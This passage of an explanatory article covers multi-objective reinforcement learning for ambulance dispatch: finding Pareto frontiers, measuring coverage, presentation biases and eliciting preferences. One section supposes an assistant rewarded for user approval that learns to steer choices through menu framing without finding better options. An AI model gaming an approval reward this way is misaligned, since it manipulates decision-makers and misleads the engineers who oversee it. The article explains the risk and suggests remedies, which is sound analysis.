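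Results also vary by chance from day to day, so a policy that averages 76 percent will fall below 75 percent on many days. A value vector does not show how many. An authority with a daily standard should ask for the share of simulated days on which each policy meets it, and could make that share a separate objective.

A policy can also be adjusted during the day. A dispatcher that keeps a tally could move a vehicle into the countryside if rural calls have gone badly by noon. Deschamps and colleagues describe methods that do this by feeding the rewards earned so far back into the policy. Weighted sums don't require a tally, because a policy based only on the current situation can achieve the best total.

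### Ways to search for policies

The oldest approach is to train a policy for one set of weights, then repeat with different weights. If the engineers try urban weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, they train 11 times and get four different policies. If they try only 0, 0.5 and 1, they miss B.

A method called Optimistic Linear Support chooses the weights more carefully. Training with all the weight on urban calls finds A, and training with all of it on rural calls finds D. These two tie at an urban weight of about 0.56, which is where an undiscovered policy could improve most on both, so the engineers train there next and find C. C and A tie at about 0.67, and training there finds B. Training at the three remaining ties (0.33, 0.59 and 0.77) finds no new policies, so the search can stop after seven runs. If each run found the best policy for its weights, this proves that the convex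 coverage set is complete, but it provides no information about E.

A simple grid of weights becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weight settings for two objectives, 66 for three, 43,758 for nine and more than three million for 16. Researchers have therefore tried to train one neural network to produce many policies. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) gave the network the weights as an extra input, so that changing the weights changes its behaviour without retraining.

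Their method, Envelope Q-learning, predicts the long-run result on every objective for each possible action. To improve a prediction, it adds the reward just received to the best prediction for the next situation. An earlier method looked for that best prediction only among those made for the current weights. Envelope Q-learning also considers predictions made for other weights and takes whichever scores highest under the current ones:

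target = r + γQ(s′, a*, w*), where a* and w* maximise w · Q(s′, a, w′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, Q is the list of predicted results, w is the current set of weights, and the search runs over all actions a and all weights w′. If the system finds a good way to cover the villages while training for rural patients, it can immediately use it when training for a more even balance. On the video game Super Mario Bros., Yang and colleagues' method achieved roughly twice the earlier method's average utility with randomly chosen weights. But it still assumes weighted sums, so it cannot reach frontier points that lie in a dent, such as one shown in their diagrams.

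Pareto Conditioned Networks take a target as input instead of weights. The authority could ask for 76 percent urban and 66 percent rural, and the network would choose actions aimed at that result. The system begins by acting at random and recording every run. Each action in a recorded run was, in hindsight, a way to get the results that followed, so the network learns to predict the action from the situation, those results and the time left. The system then picks one of the best results so far, raises it slightly on one objective, uses that as the target for a new run, and adds the run to its records. It removes poor or near-identical runs so that the records cover different parts of the frontier. During a run, it subtracts the rewards already earned from the target, so its input reflects what it has earned so far.

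Reymond and colleagues tested this on a simulated submarine that trades fuel against treasure, where the frontier has ten points and curves inwards. At its best, their network found all ten, while a rival method based on weights found only the two extremes. Their method is weaker on problems like ambulance dispatch, where much depends on luck. The network learns from the results of single runs, so a quiet day can make a poor decision look like a reliable route to good results.

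Exact methods find the whole frontier without sampling, but only if the engineers know every situation that can arise and the probability of each outcome. A problem with five situations and five possible actions in each has 3,125 deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation. Li and colleagues show that engineers don't have to compare them all. If policies that sometimes choose at random are also allowed, the achievable results form a solid shape with flat faces, and each corner is the result of a deterministic policy. The policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one situation, so each has only 20 candidate neighbours. The algorithm finds one corner with ordinary methods, checks its neighbours, keeps the faces that belong to the frontier, and moves from corner to corner until none remain.

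The flat faces explain why sampling weights can miss parts of the frontier. In the ambulance example, B, C and every mixture of the two tie only at w = 10/17, and a randomly chosen weight will almost never equal that value. With two objectives, joining neighbouring points with a line afterwards is easy. With three or more, working out which corners belong to the same face is much harder. A real ambulance service also has far too many situations to list, and *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) calls exact methods computationally intractable in high-dimensional problems.

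### How many objectives current methods can handle

Real decisions can involve far more than the two to four objectives usual in research. Hayes and colleagues cite a study that lists about 17 objectives for buying a single tank.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) worked with up to nine objectives in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, C-MORL, first trains several policies with fixed weights, then looks for gaps between them. It starts from a policy beside a gap and improves one objective while keeping the others above a set fraction of their current level. If that fraction is 0.9 and the search starts from B, the urban figure must stay above 75.6 percent, and E has the best rural figure within that limit.

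On a nine-objective problem in heating a building, C-MORL covered about 9 percent more of the space of possible results than the best other method that finished. Three methods exceeded the 100-hour time limit. But when a user states weights, C-MORL selects the stored policy with the highest weighted sum, which is never E. So even after a method has computed and stored a policy like E, the authority has to look through the stored list to find it.

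Park and Sung handled 16 objectives in their traffic-light problem by compressing the 16 rewards into four. Each compressed reward is a weighted average of the rewards for all the lanes, which guarantees that the best policies for the four rewards also lie on the frontier for the original 16. Their method covered about 38 times as much of the space of results as the same learning algorithm without compression. But users can express fewer preferences. If every compressed reward gives a lane at most a fifth of the weight, users can't give that lane more than a fifth either, even if it leads to a hospital. The software chooses the averages to preserve as much information about the rewards as possible, without accounting for which choices people care about most.

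The newest work improves the quality of the search more than it increases the number of objectives. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simple neural networks in an existing algorithm, which accepts weights as input, with more modern ones, but still assumes weighted sums. The solutions improved substantially across seven simulated control tasks, although the system chose its training weights at random. Much of the gain came from predicting the whole range of possible totals instead of just their average.

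*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) replaces the weighted sum. Its method starts from an ideal point that is at least as good as anything achievable on each objective, multiplies a policy's shortfall on each objective by that objective's weight, and looks for the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal point of (90, 90) and an urban weight of 0.63, E's largest weighted shortfall is 8.9, against 11.1 for B and 12.6 for C, so the method selects E.

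Kubo and colleagues use a smoothed version of this rule and allow policies that act at random, so their method can also find mixtures of B and C that weighted sums miss. They prove that each choice of weights gives exactly one value vector and that, as long as no weight gets too close to zero, a small change in the weights has only a limited effect on the results. This would spare a decision-maker the sudden jumps between policies that weighted sums cause. The proof covers small problems in which the system can list every situation. For neural networks, they report experiments instead of a proof, and their method had the best average rank for coverage across eight standard tasks.

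*PA2D-MORL* (2026), which presents another method for robot control, reports that approximating the frontier well is still difficult in complex tasks. Coverage can also be incomplete when the rewards are learned from people's comparisons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that the resulting policies can lie on or near the frontier without covering all of it, so the best option could be missing from the set a decision-maker receives, even if every option in it is good.

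### Checking that the frontier is complete enough

Researchers usually measure coverage by hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the graph that the policies dominate, measured from a reference point that represents very poor results. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the ambulance policies have a hypervolume of 7,216 with E and 7,180 without it. Removing E, the only policy that meets the authority's standard, therefore lowers the hypervolume by half a percent. Reymond and colleagues warn that users will find hypervolume hard to interpret, and that with many objectives a single added point can change it wildly.

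Another common measure is the average utility over many randomly chosen weights. Losing E doesn't change this average, because no weights select E. Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions, but Liu and colleagues note that a method can score well on it by finding a few similar policies and missing the rest of the frontier.

The epsilon indicator is easier to understand. It compares each policy on the true frontier with its closest substitute in the computed set and gives the worst shortfall. If the computed set omits E, its closest substitutes are B and C, each of which falls six points short on one objective. The authority can then decide whether six points matter. The calculation requires the true frontier, so it works only on test problems where that frontier is already known.

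For a real service, the authority has to test the set directly before anyone decides which options to display. It should check whether the method could find options other than those that optimize a weighted sum of the objectives, and find the best achievable result on each objective alone. It can also simulate the current dispatch rule and any rules that crews suggest. If nothing in the set matches or dominates one of these rules, the search was incomplete.

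The authority can also choose a gap and ask the engineers to fill it, for instance by finding the highest rural figure that keeps the urban figure at 75 percent or more. The engineers should repeat the whole search from different random starting points, preferably with a second method as well. If the authority doesn't care about differences below three points, the engineers can stop once new searches no longer improve the results by more than that.

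These tests can't reveal a missing objective. People have to look at what the policies do, as with the map that showed pollution around a school. A paramedic going through a simulated week under policy B might notice that one crew never gets a break. The engineers would then have to add an objective and recompute the frontier.

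## Showing the options without steering the choice

A health authority could compare the five ambulance policies on its frontier in a few minutes, but most frontiers contain many more options. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) estimate in their survey of decision-support methods, *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions, though the decision-maker usually wants only one. Whoever shortens the list, charts it and describes the options can change which policy the authority picks, even if every figure they show is correct.

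### From a finished frontier to a menu

The engineers can start by removing near-duplicates. If the authority doesn't care about differences below three points, a policy that reaches 83 percent of urban calls and 61 percent of rural ones adds little to a menu that already has B (84 and 60). The engineers should compare each candidate with the policies they have kept, not with the last one they deleted. Otherwise they could delete a long row of policies one by one because each is only two points from the next.

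They can then group similar policies. With a one-off design such as a car engine, analysts often group the solutions by their scores. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, argue that scores aren't enough for policies, because two ways of managing a reservoir may have similar average results and very different risks of disaster. Their method runs each policy 50 times and picks out the five situations in which the choice of action mattered most:

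I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

As before, Q is the predicted long-run result, so I(s) is the gap in Q between the best and worst actions available in situation s. For an ambulance dispatcher, the gap might be large when two calls arrive together and only one vehicle is free. A search algorithm then looks for groups whose members have similar scores and behave similarly in these five situations. It returns several groupings, some of which put more weight on scores and others on behaviour, and the user picks one.

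Osika and colleagues examined 12 policies for a simulated car on a motorway. The objectives were to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. When they grouped the policies once by score and once by behaviour, the two groupings mostly agreed about as often as they would by chance. Three fast policies had similar scores, for example, but video clips showed that two of them overtook freely while the third stayed well behind the car in front.

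For decision-makers without technical training, they suggest showing only the most central policy in each group. This keeps the menu short but can leave out an important policy. Suppose the engineers put A, B and E in one group and C and D in another. B is the most central policy in the first group, so the menu shows B and leaves out E, even though only E meets the authority's standards. The engineers should therefore apply any such standards before grouping the policies.

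*Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) offers another way to choose a short list, treating the solutions as candidates in an election and each objective as a voter. Engineers can then draw on the theory of committee elections, which distinguishes between choosing the best individuals, representing voters in proportion and covering a wide range of views. But if the engineers split rural calls into two objectives, rural calls get two votes instead of one.

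In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim and colleagues look for a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every formula in a family of fairness formulas. The family ranges from the plain average to the result of whoever does worst. If we treat the city and the countryside as two people, C has the highest average (75) and the highest minimum (70), and it also wins under every formula in between, so a portfolio containing only C would be enough. But that portfolio would not help the authority decide how much the city and the countryside should each count, because all these formulas treat the two alike.

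### Charts

For two objectives, a graph with one dot per policy is enough. For three or more, Osika and colleagues' survey lists four common charts. A parallel coordinates plot has one vertical axis per objective and draws each policy as a line across the axes, so it becomes cluttered with many policies. Scatter plots can compare objectives two at a time, but four objectives need six plots and nine need 36. Heat maps show results as colours, and radar charts arrange the axes like the spokes of a wheel. Software can also reduce many objectives to two or three dimensions, though this usually distorts the distances between policies.

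There is little evidence about which charts help people choose. Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, compared the four common types and, according to the survey, found a limit to how many dimensions a person can consider at once. Cibulski (2024), in *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice*, reports that specialists found her charting tool PAVED useful for their everyday decisions, and that some had adopted it four years later. But engineers whose job is comparing designs are not typical of health authority members. According to the survey, most work on decision support relies on researchers' assumptions about what decision-makers need, or at best on anecdotes, and how to help a body such as a city council is still largely an open question.

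People can rate a chart highly even when it is easy to misread. *RL4Water* (Tezcan, 2024) asked 16 computer science students to rate six charts of policies for managing the Nile. They rated the stacked bar chart and the parallel coordinates plot highest and the spider plot lowest, although some had trouble running the code for the spider plot. In the stacked bar chart, water shortages in Egypt and Sudan add to the height of a bar just as electricity for Ethiopia does. The tallest bar is therefore not necessarily the best policy, but a hurried minister could easily think it was. The students rated clarity and usefulness but did not have to choose a policy, so the test could not detect that mistake.

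### What each policy does, and to whom

Two policies can have the same scores but treat people quite differently. One version of E might spread the late rural arrivals across the district, while another with the same scores might never reach one remote valley.

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find such pairs. It uses another simulated submarine that hunts for treasure, this time with treasure on both its left and its right. Policies next to each other on the frontier may send the submarine in opposite directions. If the water on the left belonged to a hostile country, the difference would matter a great deal, but it would not appear in the scores.

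Their method records 50 runs of each policy and trains a neural network to summarise each run in three numbers, so that similar runs get similar numbers. It averages these numbers for each policy, then compares how far apart neighbouring policies are in behaviour with how far apart they are in score. If two policies score similarly but behave very differently, the method flags them for a person to inspect.

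Mone and colleagues also measure how well policies that are close in score stay close in behaviour, and the reverse, with 1 as a perfect match. The submarine's policies get about 0.5 on both measures. A simulated hopping robot with 160 policies gets about 0.95, which suggests that its scores are a good guide to behaviour. Yet of two policies with similar scores, one lunges forward with large movements and the other keeps the robot upright with small, smooth ones. It is therefore still worth comparing individual pairs when the overall figure is high. For a simulated running robot, however, the differences in the selected pairs were barely visible, so some of the pairs that people inspect will turn out not to matter.

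The method cannot determine whether a difference is important, because that depends on what people care about. Mone and colleagues leave that judgment to them. The researchers judged the robot videos themselves and did not test whether decision-makers choose better with the flags. The 2024 work on grouping had already called user studies a critical next step. In *My Phd Projects*, Osika describes interviews with decision-makers about their needs. These should help, but they can't show which display leads to better decisions.

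Until somebody runs such tests, the authority can ask for a plain-language page on each policy on the menu. The page for E would start with the share of calls that are late, which is 24 of every 100 urban calls and 34 of every 100 rural ones. It would then describe where and when the late calls happen, what a bad day looks like, and which crews work the extra hours.

The page should also show how sure the engineers are, because a dot on a chart looks exact. Osika and colleagues' survey distinguishes events whose probabilities engineers can estimate from "deep uncertainty", for which nobody has reliable probabilities. Engineers can use records of past winters to estimate how many calls next January will bring, so they can show a range. They have no similar records to predict whether the rural hospital will close, but they can simulate each policy with the hospital open and with it closed,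 and report which policies still meet the authority's standards.

### The middle of the menu

People often favour an option because it lies between two others. The consumer choice researcher Itamar Simonson described this as the compromise effect in 1989. It could also influence a public decision, such as the choice among the ambulance policies.

| Menu | Middle option | Urban calls in time | Rural calls in time |
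|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | 84% | 60% |
| B, C, D | C | 70% | 80% |
| A, B, E, C, D | E | 76% | 66% |

A member of the authority who finds the tradeoff painful and wants to avoid both extremes might pick B from the first menu and C from the second. Both menus contain B and C, so no fixed utility function could produce both choices. If the area has 20,000 urban calls and 1,000 rural ones a year, changing the menu makes 2,800 more urban calls late and 200 fewer rural ones, even though nobody has lied to her and both menus contain only policies from the frontier.

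Picking the middle option can be sensible. Somebody who knows little about ambulances may take the range of options as a clue to what is reasonable, though how good that clue is depends on the judgement of the person who chose the range.

Showing the whole frontier doesn't remove the effect either, because E is then in the middle, but it is still a better menu because it doesn't hide E.

An option that nobody would choose can also affect the choice. Suppose the engineers add a policy that reaches 82 percent of urban calls and 58 percent of rural ones. B beats it on both counts, while none of the other four policies dominates it. Next to this decoy, B looks like a clear winner, although it is no better than before. Removing dominated policies from the menu prevents this, provided the engineers have scored the policies on everything that matters.

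### Defaults and order

Defaults can strongly affect what people choose. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an online experiment in which people imagined moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82 percent stayed donors, and when there was no default, 79 percent agreed. The choice was hypothetical and took a single click, so the figures may not apply to a committee that debates for an afternoon.

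But committees also have defaults. If the authority cannot agree on a new policy, the current dispatch rule stays in force, so members who like that rule can win by prolonging the argument. The authority could decide beforehand what will happen in a deadlock, such as holding a vote between the two most popular policies or keeping the old rule for only three months.

Even the order of a list can suggest which policy is better. Sorting the policies by urban results puts A first and implies that urban calls matter most, while sorting by rural results puts D first.

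### Starting points and paths

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to whatever figure comes first. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand before passing sentence. For the same crime, judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12 months, which is more than a third of the 22-month difference between the demands. The judges knew that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor and so had no authority.

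Interactive methods need a starting point, so they are also exposed to anchoring. Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM solution methods*, studied this on a problem with three objectives. They used the structured questioning of Zionts and Wallenius and a free search, in which people move around the options as they like. People who search freely decide when to stop, and they may do so before they have moved far from where they started.

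Questions about values can also contain anchors. In "midvalue splitting", an analyst asks which result lies halfway in value between the worst and the best, which for rural calls might be a percentage between 40 and 90. The analyst has to start from some percentage, and "Would you say 50?" may get a different answer from "Would you say 80?" *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* tested this procedure on 320 people and found that the starting point could change their answers.

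Asking for weights directly doesn't avoid the problem. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan had university students choose a means of transport using two standard methods. SMART starts from the least important objective and works up, while Swing starts from the most important and works down. The two methods produced different degrees of anchoring.

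The path through the options can affect the final choice, as can the starting point. Suppose the system offers only A, B, C and D, one step at a time, to someone who cares equally about urban and rural percentages but feels a lost point one and a half times as strongly as a gained one. If she starts at A, moving to B would lose her 6 urban points, which feel like 9, and gain her 20 rural points, so she accepts. Moving on to C would gain her another 20 rural points but lose her 14 urban points, which feel like 21, so she stops at B. If she starts at D, moving to C would gain her 20 urban points and lose her 10 rural points, which feel like 15, so she accepts. Moving on to B would gain her 14 urban points but lose her 20 rural points, which feel like 30, so she stops at C.

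Somebody who weighed gains and losses equally would reach C from either end. But if the system adds E between B and C, even this person can stop at B. The next step from there is now E, which looks like a bad trade because it gains 6 points and loses 8, so they never see C, which they would have preferred.

In 2016, Tuomas Lahtinen and Raimo Hämäläinen found a related effect in "even swaps", a method in which people simplify a decision by naming trades they consider equally good. Different sequences of trades systematically led to different choices because small biases, including stronger feelings about losses than gains, added up.

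In Ceyhan's ParetoChat too, the solution a user selects may depend on where they start and the path they take. Users can save solutions, return to earlier ones and ask for a solution between two they have already seen. These features let users leave a path, but they only help users who suspect that they should.

### Wording, axes and the number of objectives

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and 78 percent of that group chose the gamble.

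The ambulance figures easily allow this. Moving from B to C nearly doubles late urban calls, from 16 to 30 percent, and halves late rural ones, from 40 to 20. The same move lowers the share of urban calls reached in time by a sixth and raises the rural share by a third. Speakers for the city and the villages would each naturally cite the late calls in their own area.

Chart axes can cause a similar problem. Many programs, including ParetoChat, stretch each axis so that it runs from the worst option to the best. On a chart of all five policies, the urban axis runs from 50 to 90, and the drop of 6 points from A to B takes up 15 percent of it. If somebody removes D, the axis runs from 70 to 90 and the same drop takes up 30 percent, so the urban loss from helping the villages looks twice as large. Using an axis from 0 to 100 for every objective avoids this when all the results are percentages.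 When some results are in money and others in deaths, no scale is obviously neutral, and the chart should at least print the actual figures.

Splitting an objective into parts can change the choice before anyone draws a chart. In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave an objective more total weight when the analyst had divided it more finely. Suppose the authority gives equal weight to urban and rural calls, which makes C the best policy. The engineers then split urban calls into the centre and the suburbs, and each policy performs the same in both. If the authority still weights every objective equally, urban calls now get two thirds of the weight, and B becomes the best policy.

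The Nile problem that Tezcan's students looked at has four objectives for three countries. Sudan wants enough water and Ethiopia wants electricity, while Egypt has one objective for its water supply and another for keeping the water behind its dam high enough to generate power. Anyone who weights all four equally gives Egypt half the total weight, perhaps without meaning to.

Splitting an objective is sometimes justified, as with the pollution around a school. In that case, the engineers can first ask how much urban calls matter as a whole, then how to divide that weight between the centre and the suburbs. They can also repeat the exercise without the split to see whether the preferred policy changes.

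### Influence with and without a motive

Any way of presenting options influences the choice a little, if only through their order or which one is in the middle. An engineer who wants to be fair can choose a rule for selecting the options before seeing the results. For example, the rule could include the best policy for each objective, then add the policies that leave the smallest gaps between options. The rule will still favour some policies, but the engineer won't have known which ones when choosing it.

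A designer with a stake in the outcome can use the same effects on purpose. Suppose the contractor that runs the ambulances earns more from urban calls and wants the authority to choose B over C. It can offer A, B and C, list them in order of urban results, and mention that C nearly doubles late calls in the city. All of this would be true, so checking the figures wouldn't expose the contractor. The authority would do better to ask why each policy is on the menu and what the contractor left out. If the contractor tested several menus on an audience and kept the one that led the most people to choose B, the drafts are the best evidence that it was steering the choice.

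A system can also learn to steer without anyone wanting it to. Suppose engineers train a decision-support assistant with a reward whenever the user accepts its proposal. As a rough approximation:

approval = quality of the option + effect of the presentation

The assistant earns the same reward for increasing either part. Finding a better ambulance policy may take days of computing, while placing a mediocre one between two extremes takes almost no time. If decision-makers approve menus of three quickly but ask more questions about menus of five, training will favour menus of three. This happens even if the assistant has no preference between city and countryside. Its engineers may mistake the rising approval rate for an improvement in its proposals.

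It would help to reward the assistant for something other than approval, such as how highly users rate the result after six months of experience with it. But those ratings take a long time to collect, and people tend to get used to whatever they have. The engineers can also build the menu by a fixed rule and train the assistant only to search for policies. The assistant then can't change how the options are presented, so it can gain approval only through the options themselves.

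Conversation makes this harder, because an assistant that writes its own explanations controls far more than the order of a list. Misitano, Afsar and colleagues developed R-XIMO, which helps a decision-maker improve one objective by suggesting another to give up. They tested it numerically and in a case study with a real decision-maker, and found its explanations sound. But a sound suggestion can still narrow the discussion. If the authority asks for faster rural ambulances and the system suggests accepting slower urban ones, members may not consider spending more money instead.

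A tool that misunderstands the user's priorities can have the same effect as one that steers the choice. In one ParetoChat session, the user wanted a strict order of priorities, with the second objective counting only after the first was as good as possible. The formula did not clearly match this until the fifth trial, after the user had asked for it by its technical name, "lexicographic optimization". A member of a health authority is unlikely to know the term and might have settled for one of the earlier results.

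### Testing the safeguards

The authority can compare the policies under several framings. It can view each policy in terms of both calls reached and calls missed, and start half its members at A and the other half at D. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation* is based on a similar expectation that an anchor on the opposite side, or no anchor, would reduce the bias. If members reach the same policy under every framing, presentation probably didn't decide the matter. If their choice changes with the framing, the authority learns this before the policy affects anyone. The main drawback is the extra time, and members who remember their first answer may repeat it just to look consistent.

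If a thousand patients each see the policies in random order, the effects of order largely cancel out across the group, but they don't for a council making a single choice. There, shuffling replaces a deliberate bias with an accidental one. Giving each council member a separately shuffled list before the meeting is better. Shuffling doesn't reduce the compromise effect, because B's results lie between those of A and C wherever B appears on the page.

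**Access to the full frontier.** Few members will read hundreds of policies, so the direct benefit of publishing them all goes mainly to people with a reason to search. A doctor from one of the villages who suspects that the menu is missing something could search for policies that reach at least 65 percent of rural calls and 75 percent of urban calls, and would find E. This works only if the published list has a search tool and covers the whole frontier. The list also has to come out before the decision, unlike The Boston Globe's model of the school timetable.

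**Menus built by an independent party.** An auditor with no stake in the contract has no reason to favour B, but the order of the auditor's menu and the option that falls in the middle could still steer the choice. Opposing interests could instead build the menu together. The city hospitals could nominate two policies and the rural clinics two more, and the auditor could add any policy that meets the authority's standards and remove any that another policy dominates. Each side would then have a reason to look for the other's omissions. Everyone who builds the menu needs access to the simulator, because people who can only choose from the contractor's list can't discover policies the contractor never computed.

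The authority can also test a menu before using it. It could randomly assign residents to see either A, B and C or B, C and D, then compare the share in each group who prefer B to C. It would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in that share from 50 to 35 percent. Tests of decision-support tools often have far fewer participants.

Many studies also test whether people can steer a system towards a known target. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) recruited 21 online workers to choose AI-generated magazine covers, balancing realism against vivid colour to match a goal the researchers had set. Because the participants weren't choosing what they themselves wanted, this design can't show whether the system was steering them.

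If the two groups of residents choose differently, the authority can ask a new group to choose between B and C alone, since a menu of two has no middle option, and then offer a choice between the winner and E. It shouldn't average the two groups' answers or keep whichever menu gave the more convenient result. Each comparison should come with the same page of plain description, including who is likely to wait longer for an ambulance.

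## Learning preferences through questions during training

The health authority doesn't have to wait for a finished frontier. An interactive method asks it questions during training and uses the answers to decide what to train next. Hayes and colleagues trace the idea in reinforcement learning to a 2011 paper by Vamplew and colleagues. Most versions repeat four steps:

1. Keep a set of utility functions that the decision-maker might have, usually with a probability for each.
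2. Choose a question whose answer should narrow that set as much as possible.
3. Raise the probability of the functions that fit the answer and lower the others.
4. Train policies that score well under the functions that are still likely, then ask again.

### From answers to weights

Suppose the authority's chair has the final say, her utility function is a weighted sum, and she never gives a wrong answer. If she chooses C over B, her urban weight must be below 0.59. If she then chooses C over D, it must be above 0.33. C has the highest total for every weight in that range, so two answers are enough to identify it as her best option. She doesn't have to say whether her weight is 0.4 or 0.5, and the engineers can stop improving policies for weights outside the range.

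Real people make mistakes, so most systems treat an answer as evidence rather than proof. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person with weights w chooses policy i over policy j:

P(i over j | w) = exp(u(i)/s) / [exp(u(i)/s) + exp(u(j)/s)]

Here u is the weighted total, and s is a scale that sets how easily the person can tell policies apart. With s = 5, the person has a 50 percent chance of picking each of two policies with equal totals. A 5-point lead raises the chance of picking the better policy to 73 percent, and a 15-point lead raises it to 95 percent.

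To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the chair's urban weight is one of four values and the system first gives each a probability of 25 percent. When she answers, the system multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that weight would have given her answer. It then rescales the four products to add up to 100 percent. For a weight of 0.45, the chance of choosing C over B is 72 percent, and 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18. The four products add up to 0.53, so the new probability is 0.18 / 0.53, or 34 percent.

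| Urban weight | Best policy | Chance of choosing C over B | Probability after that answer | Probability after also choosing C over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | D | 93% | 44% | 24% |
| 0.45 | C | 72% | 34% | 40% |
| 0.70 | B | 32% | 15% | 24% |
| 0.85 | A | 14% | 7% | 12% |

After one answer, the most likely weight favours D, because someone who cares mostly about the villages would be the most likely to prefer C to B. After the second answer, C becomes the most likely choice, but with a probability of only 40 percent. The same two answers were enough to settle the choice when we assumed the chair couldn't be wrong. Allowing for mistakes therefore means asking more questions.

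### Choosing the next question

*MORAL* (2022), by Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, asks about the pair of options for which the system is least able to predict the answer. Before the chair has answered any questions, the system in the example predicts that she will choose C over D with a probability of 71 percent, C over B with 53 percent, and A over D with 51 percent, so it should ask about A and D first. This is a good choice because, if she picks D, the combined probability of the two weights that favour the city falls from 50 percent to 4 percent, compared with 22 percent after she picked C over B.

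Taken literally, though, the rule can favor useless questions. If the system offers two identical policies, the chair is equally likely to pick either one whatever her weights are, so her answer is as hard to predict as possible but reveals nothing about those weights. The options in a question must therefore also differ enough to matter. Asking her to choose between B and F is pointless too, because B dominates F.

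### When no weights fit

Now suppose the chair likes E best and chooses it over both B and C. E lies in a dent in the frontier, so no weight is consistent with both answers. If the system assumed perfect answers, it would rule out every candidate utility function, and the engineers would see that something was wrong.

The probabilistic version gives no such warning. It treats her answers as slips. Starting again from 25 percent each, the probabilities of the four weights become 15, 25, 31 and 29 percent. The most likely weight is 0.70 and the average is about 0.61. Both select B, which the chair has just rejected in favour of E. Engineers can catch this by checking how well the model predicts the answers it has already received. Even the weight that best fits this pair of answers gives it only a 16 percent chance. Two answers could still be slips, but if the chair keeps answering this way,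 the engineers should replace the weighted sum.

A common replacement is a Gaussian process, which doesn't assume any particular formula for utility. It estimates the person's utility for every possible value vector and measures the uncertainty of each estimate. Similar vectors get similar estimates, so if the chair prefers E to both B and C, the estimates rise for E and for policies with similar results. The system can then recommend these policies.

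Because of this freedom, the system starts with less information about the person's preferences. It doesn't even assume that reaching more patients is better. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, found two ways to help. They had the system assume equal weights for the first five questions and then drop the assumption, because keeping it longer eventually made the results worse. They also added comparisons that the system can answer without asking the person. In the ambulance example, it would record that every policy is better than an imaginary one with the worst result on each objective (50 and 40 percent) and worse than an imaginary one with the best (90 and 90 percent).

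### Ways of asking

Zintgraf and colleagues learn people's preferences through comparisons, which they regard as easier and more consistent than scoring each option. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, and the numbers can change with their mood. People can also express preferences in several other ways, and each gives the system different information.

| Question type | Possible answer | What it implies | Main drawback |
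|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | C rather than B | Urban weight below 0.59 | Each answer carries little information |
| Ranking | C, then B, D and A | Urban weight between 0.47 and 0.56 | Long lists are hard work |
| Target levels | At least 75% urban and 65% rural | E | People may ask for the impossible |
| Demonstration | A dispatcher handles a simulated day | Weights that would explain the dispatcher's actions | Priorities are mixed up with skill and habit |

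Rankings also test whether a weighted sum fits the chair's preferences. She could put A, B, C and D in 24 different orders, but a weighted sum can produce only seven of them. If she gives one of the other 17, the engineers have reason to doubt the formula.

Target levels need only one answer from the user and can express standards that no weighted sum can. They work best for people who already have some idea of what is achievable. A user who asks for an impossible 80 percent on both objectives learns only that no such policy exists. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) describes an earlier method by Vamplew and colleagues that lets the user move the target during training while the system tries to get as close to it as possible. A user who starts with an impossible target can therefore correct it after seeing what the system achieves.

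Zintgraf and colleagues compared pairwise choices, full rankings, and two methods that combine them. With pairwise choices, the person compares the winner of each question with a new option in the next. With rankings, the person fits each new option into a growing list. In "clustering", the person picks the best option and sorts the rest into groups. In "top-rank", the person ranks the best few and leaves the others in one group. The researchers first tested the methods on simulated users with five objectives. Full rankings generally gave the best results, and pairwise choices gave the worst, especially when the simulated users made many errors.

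They then recruited 50 people online and gave them a minute with each of three question types to find a good job offer. The offers differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation. Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions in the minute but eight to ten of the others, and all three types led to jobs of similar quality. Most people preferred ranking for a decision-making tool, although slightly more of them found it too much effort. They felt better understood when they made pairwise choices. Clustering was the least popular. As in the magazine-cover study, the researchers had told participants which preferences to follow, so the test can't show whether the questions help people work out what they themselves want.

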